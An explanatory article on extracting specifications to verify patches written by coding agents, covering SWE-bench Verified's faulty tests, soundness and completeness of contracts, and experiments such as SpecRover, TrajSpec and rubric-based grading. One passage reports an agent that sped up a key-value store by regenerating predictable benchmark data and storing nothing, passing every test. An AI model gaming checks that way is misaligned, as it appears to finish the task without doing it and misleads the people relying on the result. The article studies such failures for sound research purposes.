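# Extracting a written specification to verify AI-written code

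## What it means to check a patch against a written specification

Coding agents are language models with tools for searching files, editing code and running commands. They produce code faster than people can review it (Lahiri, 2026, *Intent Formalization*), and somebody still has to decide whether the code is right. In one family of methods, a language model first writes a specification, which is a statement of what the code should do, and a person or a program then checks the code against it. Deriving the specification from other material, such as a bug report or the existing code, is called specification extraction. The extracted specification is called the verification target because it determines whether the code passes or fails. These methods therefore depend on whether a model can extract a specification reliable enough to check code against.

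### From issue to tested patch

Work on an existing program usually starts with an issue, a bug report or feature request in ordinary language. A coding agent reads the issue, looks through the repository (the project's source files and their history) and produces a patch, a proposed change to the code. Tests then call the code on chosen inputs and compare the outcomes with expected ones. If all the tests pass, the patch looks finished.

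A test suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought of. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a patch "plausible" when it passes a particular suite, and "correct" only when it meets the requirement wherever the program operates. A plausible patch can fail on an ordinary input. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an issue with how Django, a Python web framework, sends a database password to another program. The function that sends it accepts only strings. The developers' test used the password "secret", which is already a string, so 25 patches that left out the conversion to a string passed. All 25 fail when the password is a number. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django case, in which the tests check the output of escape() but never exercise urlize(), a downstream function that the change also affects.

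### SWE-bench Verified

Both cases come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that many experiments with extracted specifications use. The original benchmark, *SWE-bench* (2023), collected 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories, each pairing a real issue with the change that developers made to resolve it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from this set, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

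The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests that decide the outcome. These hidden tests include some that fail on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue, and others that already pass and should keep passing. An agent's resolution rate is the share of issues for which its patch passes every hidden test. The human-written fix, or reference patch, counts as correct. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that around 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour and that nearly half come from Django.

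The hidden tests let a fair number of wrong patches through. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes this partly to the benchmark running only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests and re-ran 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents, and 2,184 of them, about one in five, failed. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor looked for tests that a passing patch would fail and the reference patch would pass, and rejected 26.8% of the passing patches on that evidence. Both figures may count some correct patches as wrong, because each study used the reference patch as the standard, and a patch can behave differently from it on some input while still doing what the issue called for. Yu and colleagues had a model loosen tests that were tied too closely to the reference patch, which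 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Some tests also reject good patches. OpenAI had engineers re-examine 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced implementation details. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker pylint fail any patch that lacks a function named get_annotation, although that name does not appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour outside the description. One task from the algebra library sympy describes a single defect in a function, but its tests cover three. The 138 were hard cases, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the faulty ones would make up about 16% of the 500, well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier.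 The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, but the page still gives the older estimate. Epoch also leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines.

OpenAI found a second fault, contamination. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the issue text, evidently because they had seen them in training. This matters for specification extraction because a model that remembers the fix can write an excellent specification from memory, and researchers would wrongly credit the extraction. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that one are broken. Comparing two methods on the same 500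 tasks is still informative because both face the same bad tests, but a difference of a point or two means very little.

### Writing the standard down first

Checking against an extracted specification adds a written step between the issue and the verdict. Systems differ in detail, but the process has four steps:

1. Collect evidence of intent. The model gathers the issue, any discussion under it, the relevant code and the existing tests.
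2. Write the specification. The model states what behaviour must change and what must stay as it is.
3. Check the patch against the specification. Depending on the form of the specification, the checker is a person, another model, a test runner or a prover.
4. Keep the specification and the verdict together. Wu and colleagues would have evaluators also record where each test came from, what the patch-writing system could see, what supplied the expected outcomes, which tests actually ran, and how reviewers settled doubtful cases.

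In the Django password case, a model that had looked up the function's requirements could have written that the password must be passed to the function as a string, whatever its type in the settings. Anyone checking a patch against that requirement would have a reason to test the patch with a numeric password.

Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, gives a smaller example. A user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], the function might keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4]. It might also drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. The request fits both, and a typical language model writes code that keeps one copy. A postcondition, which is a statement of what a function must guarantee when it finishes, removes the ambiguity. Lahiri's version has two parts: every number in the result occurs exactly once in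 the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input appears in the result. In symbols, for every integer x,

x ∈ result ⇔ count(x, input) = 1.

The output [1,3,4] satisfies the condition. The output [1,2,3,4] violates it, because 2 occurs twice in the input.

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that code meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification matches what the requester wanted. In the example, code that returns [1,2,3,4] fails verification against Lahiri's postcondition. But if the user wanted one copy of each number, the code is right and the postcondition is wrong, and verification would not reveal the error.

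### Forms a specification can take

The same requirement can take several forms, which differ mainly in how a checker applies them and how many inputs the check reaches.

| Form | "Remove duplicates", dropping repeated numbers | How the check works | Inputs it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,3,4] | Run the code and compare | That one |
| Rubric | "Drops every number that occurs more than once: 3 points. Handles an empty list: 1 point." | A person or a model reads the patch and marks each criterion | Whichever the reader thinks of |
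| Assertion | The postcondition as a line of ordinary code | Run the code; the line raises an error if the condition is false | Every input that somebody runs |
| Formal contract | The postcondition in a language with exact meaning, with any precondition | A verifier tries to prove that the code always satisfies it | All inputs that the precondition allows |

A precondition is a condition that must hold before the function runs, such as the list containing only integers. A verifier is a program that attempts a proof, and it needs the contract in a language built for that purpose, such as Dafny or Verus. Assertions work in Python, Java or any other mainstream language, so a project can adopt them at once. Lahiri's own spectrum leaves out rubrics and extends one step further, to specialised languages in which the specification is complete enough to generate the code automatically, leaving no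 separate patch to check.

Rubrics are the easiest form of specification to write and can cover requirements that are hard to check by running code, but grading a patch against them takes judgement. Structured prose, such as EARS, a fixed format for requirements in ordinary language, is similar. A proof covers inputs that no test would have tried, but it shows only that the code meets the contract as written.

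### Where the content comes from

The issue is the most direct evidence of what somebody wanted, but it is often incomplete. Discussion among developers may settle a point that the issue left open, or record a disagreement about it. Existing code and tests show what must keep working, which an issue rarely spells out, so Lahiri counts them as part of the intent behind any change. However, they also contain the fault that the patch is meant to fix. A specification can even be derived from the patch itself, by describing what it does. That helps a reviewer understand the change, but it is circular as a standard, because an accurate description will match the patch whether or not the patch fixes anything.

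Researchers were deriving specifications from code long before language models could read an issue. Verifiers were improving, but programmers seldom wrote the formal specifications that verifiers need. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) proposed learning these specifications from running programs, which they called specification mining. Their tool logged a program's calls to a shared library, kept the common patterns and discarded the rare ones. In their example, a program opens a network socket, uses it and closes it, except on one seldom-used path where it fails to close it. The common pattern includes closing the socket, so a verifier can use the mined rule to find the bad path. The project's page, *Specification Mining*, states the underlying assumption: "Common behavior is correct behavior." A programmer was supposed to inspect the mined specification before anyone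 relied on it.

Daikon, a tool that dates from 1999, looks at values instead of calls. It runs a program, tests 75 kinds of property against the values it observes (this variable is never zero, that list is always sorted), and reports those that always held and are unlikely to be coincidences. *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) found that it did well on small programs with known properties. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) gives a case where the output misleads. Daikon reported that the elements of a certain stack are never null, but the stack allowed nulls and the test suite had just never put one on it. *Testing Mined Specifications* (Gabel and Su, 2012) says that generalising from observed behaviour is unsound, and that mining tools commonly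 struggle with false specifications.

This limitation is worse when checking a patch, because the observed behaviour includes the bug that the issue reports. Language models improved on this because they can read the issue along with the code. Lahiri credits them with reasoning about intended behaviour, and cites model-written postconditions that caught real bugs Daikon had missed. But the models still read the faulty code, so the specifications they write can describe what it does instead of what it should do.

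### What a record adds

A model can also judge a patch without a specification. It reads the issue and the patch and returns a verdict, perhaps with reasons. The standard it applies is unstated and may change from one patch to the next.

It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, and the nearest evidence concerns human reviewers. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 agent-written patches, mixed with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers used their ordinary judgement and did not know who had written each patch. They accepted only about 68% of the human patches, and METR attributes the rejections partly to subjectivity in the last stretch of review. The maintainers were also looking at old issues without their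 usual automated checks, so the figure cannot show that a written standard would have made them agree. Even after adjusting for this noise, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent patches that pass the hidden tests. Some of those rejections concerned code quality, which a specification of behaviour would not cover.

A written specification at least lets a maintainer dispute a particular line before reading any code. Somebody else can repeat the check without trusting whoever ran it first, and the project can reuse the assertions on the next patch. When a bad patch gets through, the record helps show whether the specification or the check was wrong.

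The specification itself can still be wrong. Lahiri's postcondition for removing duplicates is clear, executable and short, but it accepts [1,1,3,4] as an answer for [1,2,3,2,4], because each number in that output occurs once in the input and the condition doesn't forbid repeats in the output. It also accepts [4,3,1], which may or may not be what the user had in mind. Wu and colleagues describe a related danger with generated tests, which can rest on the same misreading of the issue that produced the bad patch, so the patch passes them and appears correct. Lahiri argues that only the user can finally settle whether a specification is right, which is why tools such as TiCoder ask the user to approve candidate tests.

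## When an extracted specification is right, in theory

Lahiri's postcondition for removing duplicates accepts [1,1,3,4], which is a wrong answer on either reading of the request. A specification can also fail the other way and reject an answer that the user would have been happy with. Both faults depend on what the user intended, so the definitions have to start there. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, write Ô(i) for the set of outputs that the user intends on input i, and φ(i, o) for the postcondition, which is either true or false of a given input and output. The postcondition is

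- sound if it accepts every intended output, so that φ(i, o) is true whenever o ∈ Ô(i);
- complete if it rejects every other output, so that φ(i, o) is false whenever o ∉ Ô(i).

An unsound postcondition is too strong, and an incomplete one is too weak.

Some researchers define the same two words by comparing the specification with the program. In *SpecRL* (2026), a specification is sound if it permits everything the program can do, and complete if it permits nothing else. That definition suits the study of code already known to be good, but using it to judge a patch is circular, as is judging a patch by a specification derived from it.

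### The common-elements contract

Lahiri's example of a weak specification is a contract that GPT-4 wrote for a small exercise, finding the elements that two arrays a and b share. It has two clauses:

1. For every x, x ∈ result ⇒ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b).
2. No element occurs twice in the result.

Suppose the inputs are [1,2,3] and [2,3,4]. The user wants 2 and 3, once each, and the contract accepts [2,3]. It also accepts [2], since 2 is in both lists and neither clause requires the 3. It accepts [] too, because an empty list has no x to break the first clause. A function that always returned an empty list could therefore pass full formal verification.

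The fix is to replace ⇒ with ⇔ in the first clause. The result must then contain every element that is in both lists, and no others.

| Output | One-way contract | Two-way contract |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3], which is right | Accepts | Accepts |
| [] | Accepts | Rejects: 2 and 3 are missing |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects: 3 is missing |
| [2,5] | Rejects: 5 is in neither list | Rejects |
| [2,2,3] | Rejects: 2 occurs twice | Rejects |

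The second clause is needed because the two-way clause restricts only which elements appear, not how often, so on its own it would accept [2,2,3].

### Five properties

A patch to a real project can also go wrong in ways that a postcondition for one function doesn't capture. *SWE-Proof* adopts Feng and colleagues' soundness, completeness and condition on the precondition, and adds two properties for code in a repository.

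To see them separately, suppose an issue asks that common() return each shared element once and that a summary page print "none" when the lists share nothing, and that the project already has a helper, squeeze(), which removes only adjacent repeats. Each specification in the table is right except for one change.

| Property | What it requires | A specification that fails this alone | What goes wrong |
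|---|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | The precondition excludes no legitimate input | Its precondition says that neither list is empty | Code that crashes on an empty list passes |
| Soundness | Correct behaviour satisfies the specification | It requires ascending order, which nobody asked for | A correct patch that returns [3,2] fails |
| Completeness | Incorrect behaviour violates it | It uses the one-way contract | Code that always returns [] passes |
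| True assumptions | What it assumes about code outside the patch is true | It assumes that squeeze() removes all repeats | A patch that relies on squeeze() passes, yet returns [2,3,2] for [2,3,2] and [2,3] |
| Task coverage | It covers all the behaviour that the issue asks for | It leaves out the summary page | A patch that leaves the page blank passes |

Only the unsound specification blocks a good patch here. The others let bad patches through, which is harder to notice because nothing fails.

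Similar faults occur in practice. Feng and colleagues show a draft specification for a puzzle about whether an array is a rotated sorted list. The draft's precondition required more than one element, although the puzzle has no such limit. Its postcondition required the array to be sorted and rotated if the answer was "true" but set no condition for "false", so code that always answered "false" would have satisfied it.

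Assumptions about outside code are hard to avoid. One of the fixes in *SWE-Proof* concerns matplotlib, a Python plotting library, which was cutting off part of a histogram. The postcondition requires that every point lie inside the plot's bounding box and that each side of the box touch at least one point, which rules out boxes that are too large. The fix calls an existing function that returns the points, and the proof assumes that this function, in the mode used, returns all of them in order. Proving this assumption would mean verifying the function and everything it calls, directly or indirectly, so the pipeline instead runs the real function on many inputs and looks for a violation. *SWE-Proof* also requires that assumptions describe only code that the fix doesn't change, because otherwise a proof could assume that the repair works instead of proving it.

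*SWE-Proof* calls task coverage "faithfulness", and in its audit, model-written specifications failed on this property most often. The other four properties can hold for every function the specification describes while the patch fails on a function the specification leaves out.

### Scoring a specification with tests

Nobody can list the intended outputs for every possible input. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, substitutes a set of tests, each pairing an input with an expected output, and scores a postcondition on them. No implementation is needed. The postcondition counts as correct, or sound, if it accepts every expected output. For completeness, the tool mutates the expected outputs into wrong ones and computes

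completeness = wrong outputs rejected ÷ wrong outputs tried.

On the four wrong outputs in the first table, the one-way contract scores 2/4, or 0.5, and the two-way contract scores 1.

Many Dafny contracts contain phrases such as "for all" and "there exists" that a computer can't run directly, so Lahiri's tool uses the verifier to test them. For the inputs [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], it writes a function whose whole body is "return [4,5]" and has the verifier try to prove that the contract holds. Then it substitutes up to five wrong outputs per test, made by changes such as dropping a list element or adding to a number, and checks whether the proof fails. The one-way contract scored 0.6 because the verifier still accepted [4] and [5].

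The people who built the dataset had reviewed that contract by hand and labelled it "strong". They gave the same label to a contract for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, although it required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so any huge number would satisfy it. Apart from a few such exceptions, specifications labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. That is encouraging for an automatic measure, but the tool could check only 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications.

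A score of this kind is only as reliable as its tests. Some sound specifications failed Lahiri's check because the tests contained copying errors, such as giving the cube of 5 as 25. Tests can also miss important inputs. In Feng and colleagues' pipeline, the model writes about ten tests with each specification, and three specifications with needless restrictions got through because the model's tests happened to satisfy them.

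The choice of wrong outputs matters just as much. The one-way contract would have scored 0 if the tool had tried only [] and [2], and 1 if it had tried only [2,5] and [2,2,3]. Random changes to an output may look nothing like the mistakes programmers or models make, and Lahiri's 2026 article gives this as a reason completeness is the harder of the two to measure. So a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the specification will catch 90% of bad patches.

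Some tasks have several right answers. In their completeness test, Feng and colleagues assume a single intended output and treat any other accepted output as a defect. On the common-elements task, this test could flag the two-way contract for accepting [3,2], which is a correct answer. Mislabelling one output has less effect on Lahiri's fraction, because it lowers the score without failing the whole specification.

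A failed proof can't always be treated as a rejection, because a verifier may fail to prove something true. For example, to confirm from the definition that 97 is prime, it may have to rule out every smaller divisor one by one. Lahiri therefore counts failures only after the verifier has proved the contract for all the expected outputs. This relies on the conjecture that nearly the same reasoning should work when only the output value changes, which seems reasonable for small examples.

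Even with perfect tests, these scores cover only one function's inputs and outputs, so they would not reveal the false assumption about squeeze() or the missing summary page.

### What a pass is worth

Checking a patch can end in four ways.

| | The check passes | The check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The code is right | A good patch gets through | The specification is unsound, or the verifier could not find a proof |
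| The code is wrong | The specification or the check has missed the error | The check has caught a bad patch |

A pass alone doesn't show which row applies. The specification "true" passes every patch. *SpecRL* points out that a Dafny proof doesn't help, because it doesn't show how much the specification permits.

How much a pass should raise anyone's confidence depends on how often wrong patches pass too. Let r be the share of patches that are right before any check, s the share of right patches that pass, and w the share of wrong patches that pass. By Bayes' rule, the share of passing patches that are right is

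rs ÷ (rs + (1 − r)w).

As an invented example, suppose 80 of 100 patches are right and 95% of those, or 76, pass the check. If 30% of the 20 wrong patches also pass, that adds 6, so 76 of the 82 passing patches are right, or 93%. Now suppose the specification tends to contain the same misreading of the issue as the code, so that 90% of the wrong patches pass. That adds 18 instead of 6, so 76 of the 94 passing patches are right, or 81%, which is barely better than the 80% that were right before the check.

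Failures also become less informative. In the first case, 14 of the 18 patches that fail are wrong, but in the second, only 2 of the 6 that fail are wrong.

Wu and colleagues warn that generated tests can share the code's misreading of a request. Specifications can too, because one model often writes both the patch and the specification. Lahiri's 2024 paper describes a case from a dataset whose builders had GPT-4 write code and specifications together, then kept the pairs for which the verifier found a proof. One exercise asked for duplicates to be removed, meaning that any repeated number should be dropped entirely. GPT-4 kept one copy of each repeated number in both the code and the specification, so the pair qualified for the dataset. The human reviewers caught the error, and so did Lahiri's tool, whose tests came from the original exercise and didn't depend on GPT-4's interpretation.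 A later section reports how often models write specifications that describe faulty code as if it were intended.

### Whether anyone but the user can judge

Checking the specification requires something to compare it with, and anything written down for that purpose is another specification that may also be wrong. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) open an article questioning program verification with an old form of this objection. The logician J. Barkley Rosser imagines being offered a precise definition to match his vague intuition of logical correctness, and asks, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?"

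This is why Lahiri treats the user as the only oracle, meaning the only source whose verdicts can be taken as right. *SWE-Proof* acknowledges that this also applies to its own benchmark, even though its specification writers could see the issue, the reference patch and the hidden tests.

The user is also an imperfect oracle. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that people often find it easier to judge a particular behaviour than to state the rule behind it, and that they revise what they want once they see a program run. A user who approves a page of formal conditions may not have noticed what those conditions permit.

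Lahiri responds by looking for partial evidence from several sources, which the theory allows. Without an oracle, we can't be certain that a specification is right, but the duplicates exercise shows that tests from outside the model can expose a misreading that a proof didn't catch.

Comparing specifications extracted separately by different models or people can help too. If they disagree about some input, either one of them is wrong or the issue leaves the point open, and someone should find out which. If they differ only in how much they require, that is weaker evidence of a problem. *SWE-Proof* built four specifications, each in a different language, for a small Django fix that clears an object's identifier when Django deletes its database record. The four are not equivalent, but all passed the project's checks. One requires little beyond a cleared identifier and a correct count of deleted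 records, while another also requires that the object stay unchanged if the database refuses the deletion.

Agreement between two specifications is useful only to the extent that their errors are independent. In the first invented case, suppose that a second specification also passes 95% of right patches and 30% of wrong ones, and that it errs independently of the first. About 72 right patches and 2 wrong ones would pass both checks, so 98% of the survivors would be right, but the checks would reject about 8 right patches. If the second specification instead passes exactly the same patches as the first, 93% of the survivors would be right, the same as with one specification. Two runs of one model on one vague issue probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and nobody can tell where from the agreement alone. Krentsel and colleagues likewise argue that adding more reviewing agents cannot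 remove the risk when they all work from the same incomplete documents.

The remaining source of evidence is the user, who can clarify a specification by answering a very small question. Lahiri describes TiCoder asking whether the shared elements of [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should be [2,2]. The user says no, which establishes that each element should appear once, without anyone having to read a contract. The answer doesn't establish the order of the result or how to handle empty lists, so the value of such questions depends on a person or program coming up with them.

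### A proof is about a model of the world

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argued that the phrase "proof of correctness" is misleading. A proof compares a program with a specification, and both are formal descriptions that people wrote and may have got wrong. Smith proposed calling what such a proof shows "relative consistency" instead.

His example is a program that factors a number C. The specification asks for A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. The programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. The specification was incomplete both times, and somebody noticed only by running the program and looking at the answer.

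Smith's larger point is about errors in the model behind both a program and its specification. In October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack because the moon had risen and was reflecting its radar signals. Smith argues that a proof would probably not have exposed the problem, because the designers had left the moon out of their model of what radar might detect. The program could have matched its specification perfectly within that model. Simulations have the same weakness, since they also rely on a model.

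Listing more requirements helps only up to a point. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees. A refrigerator that weighs more than a ton could meet this contract, but a good one would violate it if a customer unplugged it or put a running toaster inside. People reading a contract fill such gaps with common sense, which a verifier doesn't have.

Krentsel and colleagues turn Smith's argument into a framework for coding agents that names three ways an accepted program can go wrong. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what the requirements state. The model gap is the difference between the real conditions of use and the conditions that the check assumes. The evaluation gap occurs when a check fails to enforce the stated requirements under its own assumptions, for example because a test suite misses a case. A sound proof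 can close the evaluation gap, which is a real advantage over testing, but it doesn't narrow the other two. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either of those is closed.

They illustrate this with an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data under a name and returns it on request. The agent made the store six times faster and passed every correctness test. It had noticed that the benchmark's values were predictable, so the new version regenerated them on demand and stored nothing. The requirements did not include keeping whatever data clients supply, and the benchmark's data did not resemble real data. A proof that the new version met those requirements, assuming data like the benchmark's, would also have succeeded.

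The size of the model gap varies widely between patches. A function such as common() uses only its two lists, so the contract already contains almost everything relevant, and the main risk is that it misstates what the user wanted. When code interacts with a database, a remote service or a physical device, correctness depends much more on the assumptions. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to check after release. When users reject what the program does, developers should revise the requirements, the assumptions or the check itself, then repeat the whole process. If a patch passes but later misbehaves, fixing only the code leaves a specification that can let the same mistake through again.

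## Experiments with specifications in ordinary language

A coding agent can read a specification before it writes a patch, or a checker can grade the finished patch against one. Experiments with specifications in ordinary language usually report the resolution rate, which either use can raise. Only grading uses the specification to verify the patch, so a higher rate alone doesn't show that the specification is a good standard.

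### Notes that guide the repair

Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury (2024), in *SpecRover*, built an early system of this kind. They started from AutoCodeRover, an agent that finds the code behind an issue by searching a project's classes and functions. In SpecRover, the model also writes a short note on each piece of code that the search turns up, stating how that code should behave once the issue is resolved. Bug reports seldom say this, because they describe the program as a whole. The process has five steps:

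1. The model writes a test that reproduces the reported fault.
2. It searches the code, writes the notes and picks the functions to change.
3. It writes a patch, working from those functions and their notes.
4. A reviewer agent runs the test on the old code and the new code, then decides whether the patch and the test are each right. If either is wrong, the reviewer explains why and the model tries again.
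5. The project's existing tests check an approved patch. If some fail, the process starts again, up to three times.

In one issue, scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, crashed when comparing groupings whose labels were text, because its check_array function tried to convert the labels to numbers. According to SpecRover's note, the function should skip the conversion for text that isn't numeric. The first patch caught the error at one conversion, but the function attempted a second conversion a few lines later. The reviewer pointed this out, and the next patch fixed both.

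According to the paper's introduction, the reviewer receives the notes, but the published prompt contains only the issue, the test, the patch and the test's output before and after the patch. The notes therefore guided the patch, and the reviewer judged it mainly against the issue. The reviewer was also told not to trust the test. In one case from sympy, the generated test compared an object with a piece of text, so every patch would have failed it. The reviewer rejected the test and correctly approved the patch.

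SpecRover resolved 19.3% of the 2,294 issues in the original SWE-bench, compared with 12.4% for AutoCodeRover. However, AutoCodeRover ran on GPT-4, while SpecRover ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer model. The comparison is fairer on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-issue subset, where SpecRover resolved 31.0% and two other agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.0% and 26.7%. It is unclear how much of that gap is due to the notes, because SpecRover also uses a reviewer and retries, and Ruan and colleagues report no run without the notes. SpecRover cost $0.65 per issue on this subset, compared with $0.43 for AutoCodeRover.

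They compared the notes with the titles developers gave their fixes, and in 72 of 101 cases the note covered similar intent. That is encouraging, but a title is only a sentence long. The sample also includes only issues where SpecRover changed the same functions as the developers, so it leaves out cases where the system changed the wrong part of the code.

### Rewriting the issue

Some issues contain too little information for any agent to work from. Of the 207 Lite issues that SpecRover failed to resolve, the people who reviewed tasks for SWE-bench Verified had labeled 107 "ambiguous". In *Bug Report Specification Refinement with Trajectory Guidance for Automated Program Repair*, Fahim, Rafi and colleagues (2026) try to fill such gaps before the repair begins.

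Their system, TrajSpec, first lets an agent attempt the repair, then discards the patch and keeps the trajectory, a record of what the agent read and ran, and of its reasoning. From this, a model extracts the cause of the failure, the behaviour that should hold and the parts of the code involved. For each, it keeps a conclusion, the reasoning and the specific evidence in the code. The model then drafts a new report. A reviewer that can search the unrepaired code deletes unsupported claims, tones down doubtful ones and adds relevant findings missing from the draft.

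In one example, the astronomy library astropy rejected lower-case commands in a data format called QDP, although the format ignores case. The issue mentions only the commands, but TrajSpec's report also notes that the library recognises NO, the marker for a missing value, only in capitals. The developers' fix changed the code for both.

Fahim and colleagues gave the same agents different versions of each issue. As a control, a model rewrote the issue straight from the trajectory, without organising the evidence or checking it against the code.

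| Agent and model | Issues | Original issue | Control rewrite | TrajSpec report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5-mini | 300 | 41.0% | 48.7% | 59.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 300 | 54.7% | 53.0% | 64.3% |
| Agentless, GPT-5-mini | 100 | 41% | 54% | 71% |
| AutoCodeRover, GPT-5-mini | 100 | 47% | 52% | 72% |

The control matters because TrajSpec draws on a whole earlier attempt at the repair, which the original issue doesn't include. That attempt alone explains less than half of the gain with GPT-5-mini and none of it with MiniMax M2.5. When Fahim and colleagues removed only the reviewer, the result fell from 59.7% to 48.0%. Removing only the organised evidence had almost the same effect. So even as a guide, an extracted specification seems to be much more useful after something has checked it against the code. With GPT-5-mini, the whole process cost $0.11 per issue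 instead of $0.03.

These gains are large, but the experiment measures whether the repair passes the hidden tests, not whether the new report is true. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have memorised parts of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that some hidden tests cover behaviour outside the issue, so a report that widens the task can raise the score without better reflecting what the requester asked for. Surprisingly, with GPT-5-mini, TrajSpec's reports led to a successful repair of every issue that either of the other versions had resolved, although agents usually fail by chance on a few issues they resolved in an earlier run.

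### Scoring a patch against a rubric

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, use the specification as the standard. Their method, developed at the company Scale AI, works in four steps:

1. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It has 30 turns to search files, read code and run commands. It can't see the hidden tests, the reference patch or the project's history.
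2. The agent writes a rubric with four groups of criteria. "File change" covers whether the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient. "Spec alignment" covers what the issue asks for. "Integrity" rules out cheating and careless changes, such as weakening a test. "Runtime" covers how the code should behave when it runs.
3. The agent gives each criterion a weight of 3 (must have), 2 (important) or 1 (nice to have).
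4. Another model, GPT-5, reads the issue, the rubric and a patch. It marks each criterion 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not, without running any code.

With wᵢ for the weight of criterion i and sᵢ for its mark, the patch's score is

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ.

As an invented example, a rubric for the Django issue about passing a database password to another program might require that a patch change the function that passes the password (weight 3), convert the password to a string (3), leave the existing tests alone (2) and make no unrelated edits (1). A patch that meets all but the second criterion scores (3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 9 = 0.67. In one analysis, Raghavendra and colleagues count a score of at least 0.7 as acceptance, so this patch would narrowly fail.

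The patch would pass if the rubric had four more criteria of weight 2 and the patch met them all. Its score would rise to 14/17, or 0.82, although it would still lack the one change that the issue is about. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than 20 criteria per issue on average, so failing one must-have often lowers a patch's score only slightly. This matters less when the score is used only to rank patches for the same issue, because every patch is scored on the same criteria.

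The main experiment tested ranking. A fairly small model produced 16 patches for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and each method chose one patch per issue. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
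| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Patch classifier | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Using the hidden tests (upper bound) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The patch classifier is a model that reads the issue and the patch and estimates whether the patch is correct, without a written standard. For Qwen3-32B, it closes about half of the gap between random choice and the upper bound, while the rubric closes about 62%. For Qwen3-Coder, the classifier closes 41% and the rubric 56%. Raghavendra and colleagues give a margin of about 2.2 points for the 54.2% figure. Since all the methods chose from the same patches, a 4-point lead is probably real but not large.

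The rubrics' lead over the classifier may also come from reading the repository rather than from writing the criteria down, because the classifier saw no code beyond the patch. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote rubrics from the issue alone, the results for Qwen3-32B fell by 4.0 points, to slightly below the classifier, while those for Qwen3-Coder fell by only 1.4 points and stayed well above it. Giving the classifier access to the repository too would have been a fairer test of the written criteria.

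The model that wrote the rubric mattered more than the model that applied it. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, rubrics from the strongest models led to about 54% and rubrics from Qwen3-32B to about 43%, not far above random choice. Changing the grader from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort raised the result only from 52.6% to 55.0%. Part of the gap between rubric writers came from formatting, since Qwen3-32B produced a readable rubric for only 74.6% of issues and every patch scored zero without one. Rubrics also cost less than generated tests, at $0.29 versus $0.52 per issue for all 16 patches. Combining rubrics and tests gave better selection than either alone.

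### When the rubric and the tests disagree

Rubric scores agree fairly well with the hidden tests. A randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing patch about 89% of the time. That figure seems to pool patches from all issues, so some of the agreement may come from easy issues, where most patches pass and score well.

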